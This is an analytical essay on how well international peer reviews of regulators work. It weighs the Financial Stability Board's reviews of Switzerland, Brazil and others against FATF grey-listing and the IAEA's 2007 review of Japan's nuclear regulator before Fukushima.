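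FINMA and the central bank welcomed the package. The Swiss Bankers Association supported the parts on liquidity and winding down banks, but warned that FINMA could become a "super-authority" with greatly expanded powers to intervene early and impose sanctions. Centre-right parties and business groups also objected to these powers, according to Blick's *Le renforcement de la Finma déchire la classe politique* (2026). Parliament may therefore still reject the FSB's advice on early intervention. The finance department has already backed away from reforming FINMA's governance, as Bilanz's *Finma-Verwaltungsrat reisst Macht über Krisenfälle an sich* (2026) reported.

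FINMA has changed its mind on fines. In 2012 it thought it had better tools, but in April 2026 it listed the authority to impose fines among the powers it needed, along with early intervention and more freedom to inform the public about closed cases (FINMA, 2026). It wrote that it had been campaigning for stronger powers for three years, which means since Credit Suisse failed. The failure of a bank it supervised probably persuaded it, after a recommendation from foreign colleagues had not done so in 2012.

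FINMA cited the Federal Council's report and the parliamentary inquiry as the sources of these proposals. The government likewise described its August package as closing gaps that it and the inquiry had identified. Neither credited the FSB. The review may still have had some influence, since Swiss officials knew its conclusions while they were writing their own report, and governments like to present reforms as home-grown. But politicians who support the reforms can quote a parliamentary inquiry, which carries more weight in Bern than a foreign committee's mild report.

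### How much one case can prove

A sceptic can object that Switzerland is a convenient example. Most reviews recommend more staff and more inspections, so anyone who looks for old warnings after a disaster will find some. The FSB also asked Germany for more inspections of insurers in 2014, and no large insurer has failed there since. Testing whether FSB criticism predicts trouble would require counting the warnings that no failure followed, and too few large banks have failed in FSB member jurisdictions for useful statistics.

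It is also uncertain whether the weakness the FSB named most clearly contributed much to the collapse. The 2024 report attributes the collapse to Credit Suisse's governance, risk culture and strategy, followed by the rapid loss of deposits. It gives no example of an auditor concealing a problem from FINMA. The 2012 team deserves credit for describing a real flaw in Swiss supervision, but not for foreseeing the events of 2023.

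The objection has less force if the test is candour, meaning only whether the reviewers said clearly what they had found. Hindsight cannot explain the firm language on auditors in 2012, and it makes the softer language of 2024 more surprising. But criticising Swiss supervision was easier than usual in 2012, because the rescue of UBS was recent and the bank had announced a loss of $2.3 billion from unauthorised trading in London only four months earlier.

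The FSB's 2025 review of Dutch cyber resilience is a better example from calm times, since no Dutch bank had just failed. It made three recommendations, compared with ten for Switzerland, and none was as far-reaching as a new system of early intervention. But the FSB's public language about the two countries hardly differed. In its list of reports, the FSB describes the Dutch review as recommending "further steps", much as it spoke of "additional steps" for Switzerland, so a reader who saw only these summaries could not tell which country had just lost one of its largest banks.

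Canada would be a closer comparison for the first Swiss report. The FSB reviewed it at almost the same time, also by following up on the IMF's advice, and no large Canadian bank has failed since. If the Canadian report proved just as firm, the Swiss warnings of 2012 would look more like the FSB's normal practice at the time than special insight into FINMA.

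## Whether recommendations are followed

In 2012 the FSB recommended that Switzerland stop letting banks hire and pay the auditors who inspect them, and in 2024 it had to raise the matter again. Its follow-up procedure is supposed to catch such cases much earlier.

### The formal follow-up

After a country review, the FSB Handbook requires only that the government send the standards committee "a short note" on its progress one to two years later. The government writes the note itself. The Handbook does not require evidence or assign anyone to check the contents, and the review team has disbanded by then. For thematic reviews, the Secretariat reports to the committee after the same interval, relying on what members and standard setters tell it or on the FSB's other existing monitoring.

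Under the Handbook, a government that wants help can also ask the Secretariat to look for training or technical assistance among the other members. The review report can flag an issue for the next FSAP, and the government can ask the IMF and the World Bank to cover it. An FSAP is more demanding because the assessors do not have to rely on a note from the government. But FSAPs are years apart, so it may be a long time before anyone checks a recommendation again.

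If a country falls behind, the committee should be ready to propose stronger measures, which the Plenary has to approve. The Handbook gives three examples, for use "on a graduated basis":

1. The FSB Chair writes to the member and sets out the Plenary's concerns.
2. The Plenary discusses the matter with the member.
3. The FSB publishes the Plenary's concerns on its website.

None of these steps makes the member lose money or its seat. They work through embarrassment, first in front of colleagues and then in public. The committee is supposed to agree in advance how late a country must be before the FSB takes such steps, so that all members are treated alike. The FSB does not appear to have published these conditions, so finance ministries and journalists cannot tell when a letter is due or overdue.

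### What the public can see

The Handbook requires the FSB to publish the results of a peer review, including any assessments behind them. It has no such rule for progress notes, and none appears to be public. The ten newest entries in the FSB list of peer reviews, dated January 2024 to February 2026, are all reports or terms of reference, even though the notes on Italy and Switzerland fell due in that period under the two-year limit. The Swiss government has presumably told the committee what it has done about the auditors, but a member of the Swiss parliament would have to ask the government to find out.

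The case for keeping the notes confidential is weak. A note on progress rarely needs to mention individual banks, and governments already publish self-reported tables in the annexes to country reports. Publication might make some notes more flattering, but domestic critics, who know the facts better than a committee in Basel, could then contradict them.

There is also no public case of the FSB using graduated pressure against a member. Letters and Plenary discussions may leave no public trace, so the FSB could have used them. The third measure is public by design, however, and there is no sign that the FSB has taken it against a member in the 16 years since the reviews began. The FSB did publish a list of non-cooperative jurisdictions in November 2011, but neither of the two it named, Libya and Venezuela, had a seat in the Plenary.

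Members may have avoided publication because they were reluctant to set a precedent that others could use against them. Private pressure may instead have made publication unnecessary, but this is less likely because the FSB's own reports describe many long-standing gaps among members.

### Brazil's second review

The best result on public record comes from Brazil. In 2017 the FSB made recommendations on how Brazil regulates and supervises investment funds. It returned to the subject in 2024 and concluded that Brazil had "largely addressed" those recommendations. Most second reviews cover a new subject, so this is a rare case in which foreign experts checked whether a country had acted on earlier recommendations.

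The verdict covers only half of the first review, which also dealt with the reporting of derivatives trades. It came seven years after that review, although a progress note would have been due by 2019. In 2020 there was no report to consult on whether Brazil was acting on the advice.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement was due to the FSB. Brazil's securities regulator, the CVM, rewrote its rules for investment funds in December 2022 through Resolution 175, partly to apply the Economic Freedom Act of 2019, a domestic law that allowed funds to limit their investors' liability. The FSB's advice may have influenced the new rules, but the regulator would have had to revise them anyway.

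### Laws change before practice does

Thematic reviews offer more evidence on whether members follow recommendations, because the FSB has returned to some subjects several times. Members have usually passed the recommended laws but have been slower to make them work.

Trade reporting of over-the-counter derivatives is a good example. During the 2008 crisis, authorities could not see which firms owed what to whom under these private contracts. The G20 agreed in 2009 that firms should report every contract to a trade repository, a central database that supervisors can search. An FSB review in 2015 found legal barriers to this in several countries. Some secrecy rules prevented a bank from naming its counterparty without consent, so banks reported the trade but masked the name. Other laws prevented foreign authorities from seeing the data.

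In that review, the FSB gave members until June 2018 to remove the barriers to reporting and to access, and until the end of that year to end the masking. A follow-up published in November 2018 found progress but also some remaining barriers. Follow-up ought to work this way, with a deadline, a check soon after it and a published result. The 2024 advice to Switzerland, by contrast, had no deadlines.

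Seven years later, the FSB's interim report on implementation described the derivatives reforms as largely complete, with work remaining only in jurisdictions with a small share of global trading. But it found much less progress in the use of the reported data than in central clearing, another of the reforms. Authorities had the data but made limited use of it. A review limited to whether the law required reporting would have missed this.

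Bank resolution has followed a similar course over a longer period. The FSB adopted its standard, the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes*, in 2011 and published thematic reviews of how members applied it in 2013, 2016 and 2019. The 2016 review found that only some members, mainly those that are home to the largest global banks, had a comprehensive set of powers. The FSB's January 2026 report on resolution found that most jurisdictions had aligned their regimes with the standard and that planning at 29 global banks had continued to progress. Difficulties remained in two areas that matter most when a bank fails: finding the money to keep it running during resolution, and imposing losses on its creditors (known as bail-in), especially across borders.

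The advance from "some" to "most" is real, but it should not be counted as a separate success for each country. The EU members of the FSB changed their laws under a single 2014 directive, so one negotiation in Brussels produced several entries in the FSB's tables.

### What the 2026 grades measure

The 2026 review of public backstop funding dealt with the first of those two difficulties. Its grades also give later teams a baseline for measuring change, which the FSB has usually lacked.

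Only four of the 19 jurisdictions assessed complied fully. *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg* (Colliander, 2026) lists six that the FSB rated "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade: the EU's banking union, China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Turkey. The FSB graded the banking union, the euro area's joint system for supervising and winding down banks, as one jurisdiction.

The reasons differed. Turkey failed on every criterion. The banking union received top marks for protecting taxpayers from losses and for limiting moral hazard, the temptation to take larger risks because someone else will bear the losses. It could also pay out money quickly, but it fell short on the amount available. Its resolution fund holds about €81 billion and has no prepared route to public money beyond that. The fund may borrow in the market, but it would have to do so during a crisis and without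 a credit rating, and the FSB was unwilling to assume that investors would lend enough in time.

Caixin reported that the FSB rated mainland China "largely compliant" on recovering public losses but "materially non-compliant" on the credibility of the funding and on moral hazard. Two Chinese funds had not reached their target size, and the central bank had not completed the practical arrangements for lending to one of them. A follow-up team could check these details quickly.

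Colliander also compared the European fund with the banks it protects, and found that the total assets of the Nordic bank Nordea alone are almost nine times the size of the fund. This comparison makes the fund look weaker than it is, because shareholders and creditors bear losses first and a bank in resolution needs to replace only the funding it loses.

The reviewers counted only arrangements already in law. They therefore gave no credit for euro area governments' agreement to let their rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, lend the resolution fund up to €68 billion. Every euro country has to ratify the agreement, and Italy has never done so. In May 2026, ahead of an Italian election, the other countries stopped pressing Italy to ratify it.

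This rule is strict, but it suits a follow-up. Governments can describe a reform as planned for years, and a reviewer who accepts plans as progress will report steady improvement while nothing changes. But the rule gives a country whose law is one vote from adoption the same grade as one that has done nothing, so a short note on pending bills would be useful beside the grade.

The Italian case also shows how little peers can do about a determined refusal. The other euro countries would benefit directly from the agreement and have far more influence over Italy than the FSB has, but they gave up. Soledad Núñez, the deputy governor of the Bank of Spain who chaired the review, called for urgent further work. The FSB's *Reports to the G20*, a list with one-line summaries, states more mildly that "further work is needed" to complete the standard.

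Switzerland's grade also serves as a public report on its progress. In February 2024 the FSB recommended that Switzerland create a permanent public backstop. More than two and a half years later, the FSB still found Switzerland's arrangements materially non-compliant. The Swiss authorities' note to the standards committee might have given a fuller explanation, but the grade is the only assessment outsiders can read.

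### Reviews too recent to judge

The 2024 review of money market funds and the 2025 review of crypto-assets cannot yet show whether members follow recommendations, because each was the FSB's first measurement of how far members had carried out a recent policy.

Money market funds invest in short-term debt and let investors withdraw their money at short notice. Many investors did so in March 2020, and central banks had to step in. The FSB proposed reforms in 2021 and reviewed members' response in February 2024. According to the FSB's announcement, reproduced by Policy Commons, the review took stock of the measures that members had "adopted or planned" and left the question of whether these reduced the risk to separate work in 2026. One of its recommendations, reported by the consultancy Finadium, was that members with tools such as minimum holdings of liquid assets should consider whether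 to recalibrate them. A government could follow this recommendation without changing anything, so a later review team would struggle to determine which members had complied.

Earlier reforms of money market funds have been implemented more fully than the 2021 proposals. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which sets standards for securities markets, made recommendations on these funds in 2012. According to an FSB passage quoted by Crane Data, a publisher of news on the funds, implementation of those recommendations was well advanced, and furthest along in the largest markets. By 2024 they had been in force for twelve years, compared with three for the 2021 proposals.

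The crypto-asset review came even sooner, two years after the FSB issued its framework in 2023. CoinGeek reported that it covered 37 jurisdictions, including some non-members of the FSB. The FSB found significant gaps and inconsistencies, and warned on its *Implementation Monitoring* page that uneven rules create opportunities for regulatory arbitrage. The first formal follow-up is due between October 2026 and October 2027.

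The table sets these results beside two older subjects that the interim report also mentions.

| Subject | FSB review | Latest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at financial firms | 2010 | In 2025, banks were ahead of insurers and asset managers |
| Trade reporting | 2015 | Follow-up in 2018; by 2025 the rules were largely complete, but use of the data lagged |
| Bank resolution | 2013, 2016, 2019 | By 2026 most regimes met the standard; only 4 of 19 backstops complied fully |
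| Investment funds in Brazil | 2017 | By 2024 Brazil had largely addressed the recommendations |
| Identification codes for parties to transactions | 2019 | In 2025, adoption was still a noticeable gap |
| Money market funds | 2024 | Uneven reforms; the FSB planned to assess their effects in 2026 |
| Crypto-assets | 2025 | No follow-up yet |

An overall follow-up rate cannot be calculated because the FSB does not publish a count of recommendations made and carried out, and the results in the table use different measures. The results do show that implementation tends to continue for a decade or more after a review, well after any progress note.

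### The Quarles review

In 2025 the G20 asked for a review of 15 years of this monitoring because commitment to the reforms seemed to be weakening. Randal Quarles, a former FSB Chair, leads the review, although the FSB presented the appointment of an external chair as a sign of its accountability. Four members of the Plenary support him. One of them, Ryozo Himino of the Bank of Japan, also chairs the standards committee, which runs the peer reviews. Another, Mark Branson, heads the German supervisor BaFin and ran the Swiss supervisor FINMA until 2021. The group knows the subject extremely well, but its members, like those of a peer review team, are partly judging their own work.

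Its interim report came out on 13 October 2025. The group did no new monitoring and drew on existing information, including what members had reported about themselves. The report concluded that members had not fully achieved timely and consistent implementation, "despite the active programme of implementation monitoring" by the FSB and the standard setters. In the foreword, Quarles described a "concerning trend" of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years.

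The earliest reforms have the best record partly because members have had more time to carry them out. They have had 15 years for a reform from 2010 and only four for one from 2021. A fair comparison would measure the progress of each reform after four years. If the later reforms still lagged, fading political interest would be a plausible reason. Basel III is an exception to the pattern, with a timetable that the group noted was approaching two decades.

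The interim report left the causes of delay for later ("We should ask ourselves why") and made no specific proposal for peer reviews. Quarles recommended only that the G20 and the FSB "consider ways to enhance" monitoring and support. According to *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the next phase was to examine why the gaps exist, and the final report was to make specific recommendations on monitoring.

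In other FSB work, some governments have given reasons for not following recommendations. Since 2015 the FSB has recommended minimum "haircuts" on certain loans secured by securities, meaning that the collateral must be worth more than the loan by a set margin. According to the FSB, as quoted by Finadium, some members had not acted because they thought the cost exceeded the benefit in a small domestic market. Others were concerned about a level playing field, because other jurisdictions had put off the same rules for several years.

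The second of these reasons is a problem for the theory of peer review. The FSB expects members to imitate the leaders, but here they were waiting for the slowest members to act. In that situation, publishing a comparison of members can do harm, because it shows a cautious government that others have not acted either. A common deadline would help if members believe the others will meet it.

The FSB's summary describes the group's second report, published in October 2026, as a study of how the policy development process can help improve implementation. This is a sensible focus because members adopt policies by consensus. A government with doubts may find it easier to accept a policy and implement it slowly than to oppose it, and a review years later cannot fix that.

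But the FSB had announced that its final report would assess its monitoring tools and processes, which is a different subject. The FSB calls this document its second report, not its final one, and the summary mentions no change to peer reviews. The assessment of the monitoring tools, including any redesign of the peer reviews, therefore seems still to come.

### Reforms that were coming anyway

The FSB chooses its subjects in a way that makes implementation likely from the start, so even a perfect record would not show that reviews work.

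The committee favours countries with a recent or forthcoming major reform, and it starts thematic reviews only once implementation is well under way. Both rules have good practical reasons, since a government drafting a law can use advice better than one with no plans. But a team that arrives in the middle of a reform will recommend, among other things, that the government finish it, and the recommendation counts as implemented when the government does so.

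The share of recommendations carried out can greatly overstate a review's effect. Suppose a review makes ten recommendations and the country carries out eight, or 80 per cent, within five years. Six of the ten were already in the government's programme before the reviewers arrived. If five of those six would have happened anyway, along with one of the other four, the review accounts for only two of the eight changes.

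The follow-up rate can also understate the effect of reviews. The committee also gives priority to countries with known weaknesses, where change is harder, and this lowers the rate. A count that starts with the published report misses any problems a ministry fixed in the months before the reviewers came, and any changes other countries made after reading the report.

To isolate the effect of a review, a researcher would need to track the same reform over the same years in countries that had been reviewed on it and in similar countries that had not yet been. The first round of country reviews nearly allows this comparison. Many of its reports covered resolution, the reviews took place at different times between 2014 and 2018, and the FSB has an index that tracks resolution reforms in each jurisdiction. If a country's index rose faster after its review than the index of countries still waiting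 for theirs, the review may have helped. The researcher would also have to check that the country was not already reforming faster before the review.

The 2026 grades allow a much cruder comparison. News reports give the overall grades of ten jurisdictions, five of which had already undergone a country review that covered resolution.

| | Fully compliant in 2026 | Materially non-compliant in 2026 |
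|---|---|---|
| Earlier country review covered resolution | Japan, Hong Kong | Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Switzerland |
| No such country review | United States, United Kingdom | China, Brazil, EU banking union |

Both rows have two passes and three failures, so the comparison does not support the view that a country review leads to better preparation. It is also far from proof that the reviews had no effect, because nine jurisdictions are missing, the earlier teams may have said little about public funding, and the countries differ in wealth and in the size of their banks. All ten had also taken part in thematic reviews of resolution.

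A lottery would provide better evidence. Like the UN, the FSB could draw lots for the order in which it reviews a group of countries on a given subject, though it would lose some freedom to start with the weakest. The FSB has too few members for a lottery to detect a modest effect. Suppose that twelve countries had an early review and twelve a late one, and that four of the late group adopted a measure before their turn came. At least ten of the early group would have to adopt it for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test at the 5 per cent level).

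Classifying the recommendations takes less work. A researcher can mark each one as new or as already part of the government's plans when the review began, then compare how many of each kind the country carried out. In Switzerland, the senior managers regime would count as already planned and the recommendation about auditors as new, and only the first has advanced. These two recommendations only illustrate the method, but applying it to all country reviews since 2010 would take a few weeks.

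### What reviews may do for domestic reformers

Defenders of peer review can accept most of this and still argue that the reviews are worthwhile. Governments plan far more reforms than they complete. A bill can lose its place in the parliamentary schedule, a new minister can lose interest, and an industry can wear down a regulator. An outside report gives officials who want the reform something to quote in a budget request or a parliamentary hearing. On this view, it is sensible to choose subjects where reform has already begun, because a little outside pressure can make a difference there.

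The argument is plausible, but it works only if somebody in the country wants the change. FINMA did not want the power to impose fines in 2012, so it had no use for the FSB's support. The report must also be blunt enough to be worth quoting. A recommendation that the authorities consider their resources would do little to help an official who needs 30 more inspectors.

If the benefit of a review is that reforms happen sooner, counting completed reforms will not capture it. A law that takes effect in 2027 instead of 2029 gives two extra years of protection, but the final count is the same. A researcher would need to compare the date the law took effect with the government's timetable before the review. Because governments routinely miss their timetables, the researcher would also need the average delay for similar reforms that had no outside review.

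The FSB could collect most of this information in the progress notes. For each recommendation, the government would state whether it had planned the measure before the review, when it had expected to finish it and when the measure took effect. Each note would still fit on two pages.

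## What makes peer review bite in other fields

A government that ignores an FSB recommendation usually faces few consequences. Reviewers of money laundering controls have more power, because a bad result from them can drive away foreign money. Reviewers of nuclear regulators have about as little power as the FSB, and Japan took more than a decade to follow the advice on inspections they gave it in 2007.

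### Four sources of pressure

A review can change a government's behaviour through its colleagues abroad, through markets, through people at home who want the reform it recommends, or through the threat of exclusion.

| Source of pressure | What it needs | Whether the FSB can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing among peers | Officials who meet often and value one another's opinion | Yes, this is its main tool |
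| Markets | A clear public result that matters to banks or investors | Seldom, since most reviews have no grades |
| Domestic reformers | Someone at home who wants the change, and a report worth quoting | Sometimes |
| Exclusion | A club that members need, and colleagues willing to expel them | Only in theory |

Using a member's standing among its peers to put pressure on it takes little effort, and FSB officials meet often enough for that pressure to matter. The pressure weakens when many members are equally late, because nobody can then complain with much conviction. The UN data suggest that peers also tend to go easy on their friends.

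Market pressure is risky for the FSB to use, even where it is available, because a harsh review could start a bank run. The FSB can more safely publish blunt criticism of a country's laws or funding arrangements than of how its supervisor is handling a weak bank.

Legal scholars call non-binding standards like the FSB's "soft law". Helleiner (2010), in *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board?*, listed finding effective ways to monitor and encourage compliance among the new body's serious challenges. Verdier (2012), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, attributed the system of informal regulator networks and non-binding standards largely to its history and to political interests, and concluded that its results are mixed. He was disputing the conventional view that the system is generally rational and efficient.

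The results probably depend on who bears the cost of conforming. Peer review should be enough when a country gains by conforming, for example by using the same identification codes for firms as everyone else, although the FSB still found a noticeable gap in the use of these codes in 2025. Higher capital requirements are a harder case, because domestic banks bear the cost immediately and foreigners share the benefit.

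Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury secretary, described the FSB as a "fourth pillar" of the global economic order, alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. Quaglia (2024), reviewing Peter Knaack's book on the FSB's power and its limits, called this hyperbole. The comparison is weakest on enforcement. The IMF and the World Bank can withhold loans, and the World Trade Organization can authorise trade retaliation, but the FSB has no similar power.

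### How the money laundering lists work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The FATF and its regional partner bodies evaluate some 200 jurisdictions, most of which are not FATF members. A country with poor results goes through roughly these steps:

1. Assessors from other countries grade its laws against 40 recommendations, on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They also grade how well the system works in practice, on 11 outcomes from "high" to "low". The FATF or the regional body publishes the report.
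2. If the grades fall below set thresholds, the country normally has a year to correct the worst problems.
3. If it makes too little progress, the FATF agrees an action plan with deadlines and puts the country on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list.
4. The FATF updates the list three times a year, in February, June and October.
5. When the country has completed its plan, a team visits to check the reforms before the FATF removes it from the list.
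6. A country that does not cooperate can end up on the blacklist. The FATF then calls on other governments to demand extra checks on business with it, and in some cases to take countermeasures.

The procedure leaves room for bargaining. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) describe the path to the grey list as a case-by-case process with debate and repeated extensions. But an extension has to end at some point, and the next public update is never more than a few months away, whereas the FSB's only progress note is private.

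Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, so any economic damage comes from private decisions. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt makes euro payments on behalf of a small bank in a newly listed country. It now has to examine those payments more closely, and its supervisor may fine it if it misses a suspicious one. If the small bank brings in only modest fees, the Frankfurt bank may close the account, a practice known as de-risking. Investors who know little about the country may also treat the list as a quick guide to risk and put their money elsewhere.

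### Whether listing changes behaviour

The best-known account of this mechanism is *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, by the political scientist Julia Morse (2019). Morse argues that a public list can lead banks and investors to pressure governments into changing policy, provided that the body issuing the list is a credible judge and the listed countries are competing for capital.

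Governments do work through their action plans. Pakistan, for example, joined the grey list in 2018 and left it in October 2022, after completing two plans with 34 items in total. It is harder to establish how much money a listed country loses.

Kida and Paetzold studied quarterly capital flows in emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Their main estimates cover 81 countries, 28 of which had been on the grey list. A country in economic trouble may lose investors and be listed at about the same time, so the researchers had to separate the effect of listing from other causes. They started with 2,842 possible control variables, including interest rates, credit ratings and combinations of these. They then used machine learning to select the variables that best predicted either capital flows or listing, and included both sets in an ordinary regression.

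They estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion produces about $25 billion per quarter, so its inflows would be about $1.9 billion lower in each quarter around the listing. Direct investment, purchases of securities and other flows such as bank loans all fell by similar amounts.

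The estimate has weaknesses. Periods around a listing made up only 0.7 per cent of the data. The main calculation also counts the three quarters before the announcement as part of the event, because investors may anticipate it. With a window of only one quarter on either side, the effect shrinks to 4.8 per cent. Money had also begun to leave listed countries some quarters before the announcement, perhaps because residents expected the listing or because something else was already going wrong.

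Earlier studies, which Kida and Paetzold summarise, reached different results. Kudrle found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens. Collin, Cook and Soramaki found that the rest of the world sent 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments to listed countries, while Morse found that bank inflows fell by around 15 to 16 per cent. More recently, Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the cutoff for listing. Most of these studies found a reduction, but its size remains very uncertain.

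Researchers also dispute whether governments give in because of markets. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), a conference paper on work in progress, reports results that cast doubt on the market explanation. A finance minister might act to avoid embarrassment, or because officials fear losses that never come. If governments respond mainly to being named publicly, the FSB could get some of the same effect by publishing its members' overdue recommendations. Publication will achieve much less if they respond to lost capital, because few investors follow FSB reviews.

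### Unequal treatment and laws for show

The FATF's critics say it is hardest on countries with little influence. In February 2021 it had 19 jurisdictions on its grey list and two, Iran and North Korea, on its blacklist, and none belonged to the G20. Five years earlier, its assessors had given the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but did not put it on the grey list. This was consistent with the rules, since a few bad grades are not enough for a listing, but a small country could reasonably ask why a weakness in the world's largest financial centre counted for so little.

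The criticism is only partly right. The FATF put Turkey on the grey list in October 2021 and South Africa in February 2023. Both are members of the FATF, the G20 and the FSB, and both have since left the list. The FSB is not known to have taken comparable action against a member.

The penalty can also continue after a country has fixed the problems that led to it. Verastegui Lira found that countries recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows after they leave the list, which she links to lasting difficulties in relationships between banks. The FATF can create this pressure but cannot end it, since a bank that has closed an account has little reason to reopen it just because a government has passed the missing laws.

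A second objection is that governments under a deadline will pass whatever law the assessors want and then leave it unused. In 2013, the FATF responded to this problem by adding the grades for results in practice. These are harder to earn with a new statute, but assessors still base them on case numbers and interviews, and much of that evidence comes from the government. Pressure can also produce bad laws. Human rights groups accused Turkey of using the FATF's standards as a pretext for a 2020 law that gave the interior ministry more power over charities.

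### A review by invitation: Japan in 2007

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers governments reviews of their nuclear regulators through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service. These resemble FSB country reviews more than FATF evaluations. Senior regulators from other countries read a self-assessment and a questionnaire, interview officials and write a report with recommendations but no grades. But the government has to invite them, and it chooses the scope.

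Japan invited a team for June 2007, the second year of the service. Ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator, spent six days with the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) and also watched an inspection at a power plant. Japan had kept the scope narrow. According to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, part of the Japanese government's 2012 inquiry into Fukushima, eight other countries included the IAEA's rules on emergency preparedness in their reviews, but Japan did not.

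This was an important gap. In 2006 Japanese experts had discussed adopting the IAEA's advice to plan for immediate evacuation close to a damaged reactor. NISA opposed it, arguing that a large release was extremely unlikely and that the plan would worry residents. NISA's director general, who welcomed the IAEA team a year later, had warned, "Don't wake a sleeping child," a member of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told the inquiry.

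The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) contains several findings that look important in hindsight:

- **Independence.** NISA was attached to the energy agency of the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The team nevertheless called it "effectively independent", partly because the law required the minister to put safety first. It suggested only that future legislation could make this clearer.
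- **Inspections.** The law let inspectors enter a plant at any time but inspect it only in set periods. Beyond that, they sometimes depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended full powers to inspect at any time.
- **Severe accidents.** Japan had no legal requirements for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand, because it considered its plants safe enough. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach.
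- **Foreign experience.** Events at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan. The team recommended that NISA make sure operators learned from them.

None of these points appears among the executive summary's three main findings, all favourable, or the five pieces of advice the team wanted Japan to treat as most urgent. A minister who read only the summary would not have learned that inspectors lacked full access to the plants. In its urgent advice, the team did raise the unclear division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, and it asked NISA to keep fostering frank but formal relations with the industry.

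When assessing independence, the reviewers accepted a legal duty as evidence of how the minister would behave, without examining a case in which safety and promotion had conflicted. A stricter procedure would not have corrected this. If the FATF had graded NISA on the same evidence, it might have published a good grade.

### The follow-up that never came

Two weeks after the team left, an earthquake caused a fire at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the plant the team had visited, and NISA then spent much of its time checking the earthquake safety of reactors. IAEA guidelines call for a follow-up mission about two years after a review. In August 2009 NISA invited one for February 2010, but in November it asked to postpone the mission, citing its workload and an unfinished, broader study of regulation. The IAEA agreed. Spain, reviewed a year after Japan, scheduled its follow-up for January 2011.

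The officials responsible later told the inquiry that NISA meant to send a new invitation "only after we became confident in ourselves" about the earlier findings. They expected to settle most of the issues within two to three years. Waiting was understandable, since a mission takes a lot of preparation, but it defeats the purpose of follow-up. If an authority can wait until it is ready, reviewers will come only when it has good news.

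NISA had not sent a new invitation by 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down.

### What the inquiries found and what changed

Investigators judged NISA much more harshly after the accident. After 900 hours of hearings, a parliamentary commission found that NISA's relationship with the plant's operator, TEPCO, amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The government's inquiry concluded that the authorities had known they should bring Japanese rules into line with IAEA standards and had mostly failed to do so, which is one of the main criticisms in the Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report*. The IAEA's own 2015 report blamed a widespread belief,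 which regulators had not challenged, that such an accident was "simply unthinkable", according to Dalton's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was 'Simply Unthinkable', Says IAEA Fukushima Report* (2015).

The IAEA's reviewers have sometimes received too much credit. In 2007, an IAEA team called for stronger inspection powers for Japan's regulator but was largely satisfied with the regulator's independence. A 2011 article in the Kyiv Post nevertheless stated that Japan had ignored a 2007 IAEA call for a more powerful and independent regulator.

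It is also doubtful that following the advice would have prevented the accident. Giving inspectors full access would not have led to a higher sea wall. More work on severe accidents might have led to mobile power supplies, which IAEA experts recommended after the disaster, but the 2007 suggestion was too vague to guarantee this.

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sat outside the industry ministry. The new authority invited a full IAEA review for January 2016, this time including emergency preparedness (*Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan*, IAEA, 2016). The IAEA (2016) said the authority had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence. The review team again criticised inspections. A Japanese regulator who assisted the team said the 2007 mission had raised the issue and Japan had never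 acted on it, according to the news report *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016).

This time Japan did act. By the time a follow-up team came in January 2020, inspectors had gained the right to inspect without notice at any time, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Another mission took place in early 2026, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority published the result within days of receiving it (*2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). The review procedure had changed little in the meantime, but Japan now had a regulator that wanted to prove its independence and a public that no longer took safety on trust.

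### What separates strong reviews from weak ones

The two systems differ on four conditions that seem to make a review effective. The table adds the FSB for comparison.

| Condition | FATF | IAEA in Japan, 2007–11 | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | 40 recommendations for every country | Safety requirements, but the host chose which to include | Depends on the topic; some have none |
| Comparable ratings | Yes, on laws and results | None | Only in the 2026 review of public backstops |
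| Public follow-up | Three times a year for listed countries | By invitation, then postponed | Private note; occasional second review |
| Outside consequence | Banks and investors may withdraw | None before the accident | Rarely any |

An agreed standard makes it harder for a government to argue that the reviewers just prefer their own system. The standard helps most when the government cannot remove the inconvenient parts. Ratings let outsiders compare countries without reading hundreds of pages. In its 2007 report, the IAEA rightly warned against comparing countries by their number of recommendations, but this left readers with no other measure.

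Ratings can also mislead, as they did at TEPCO. In 2008 a team from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, the industry's peer review body, found that employees at the company's head office had no consistent understanding of safety culture. TEPCO adopted seven principles, handed out a booklet about them and ran training sessions. The reviewers returned in October 2010 and gave it the top grade for its progress on this. The accident happened five months later, and the government's inquiry then told TEPCO to build a better safety culture throughout the company. The grade had measured TEPCO's real response to the recommendation but not whether the company could cope with a disaster.

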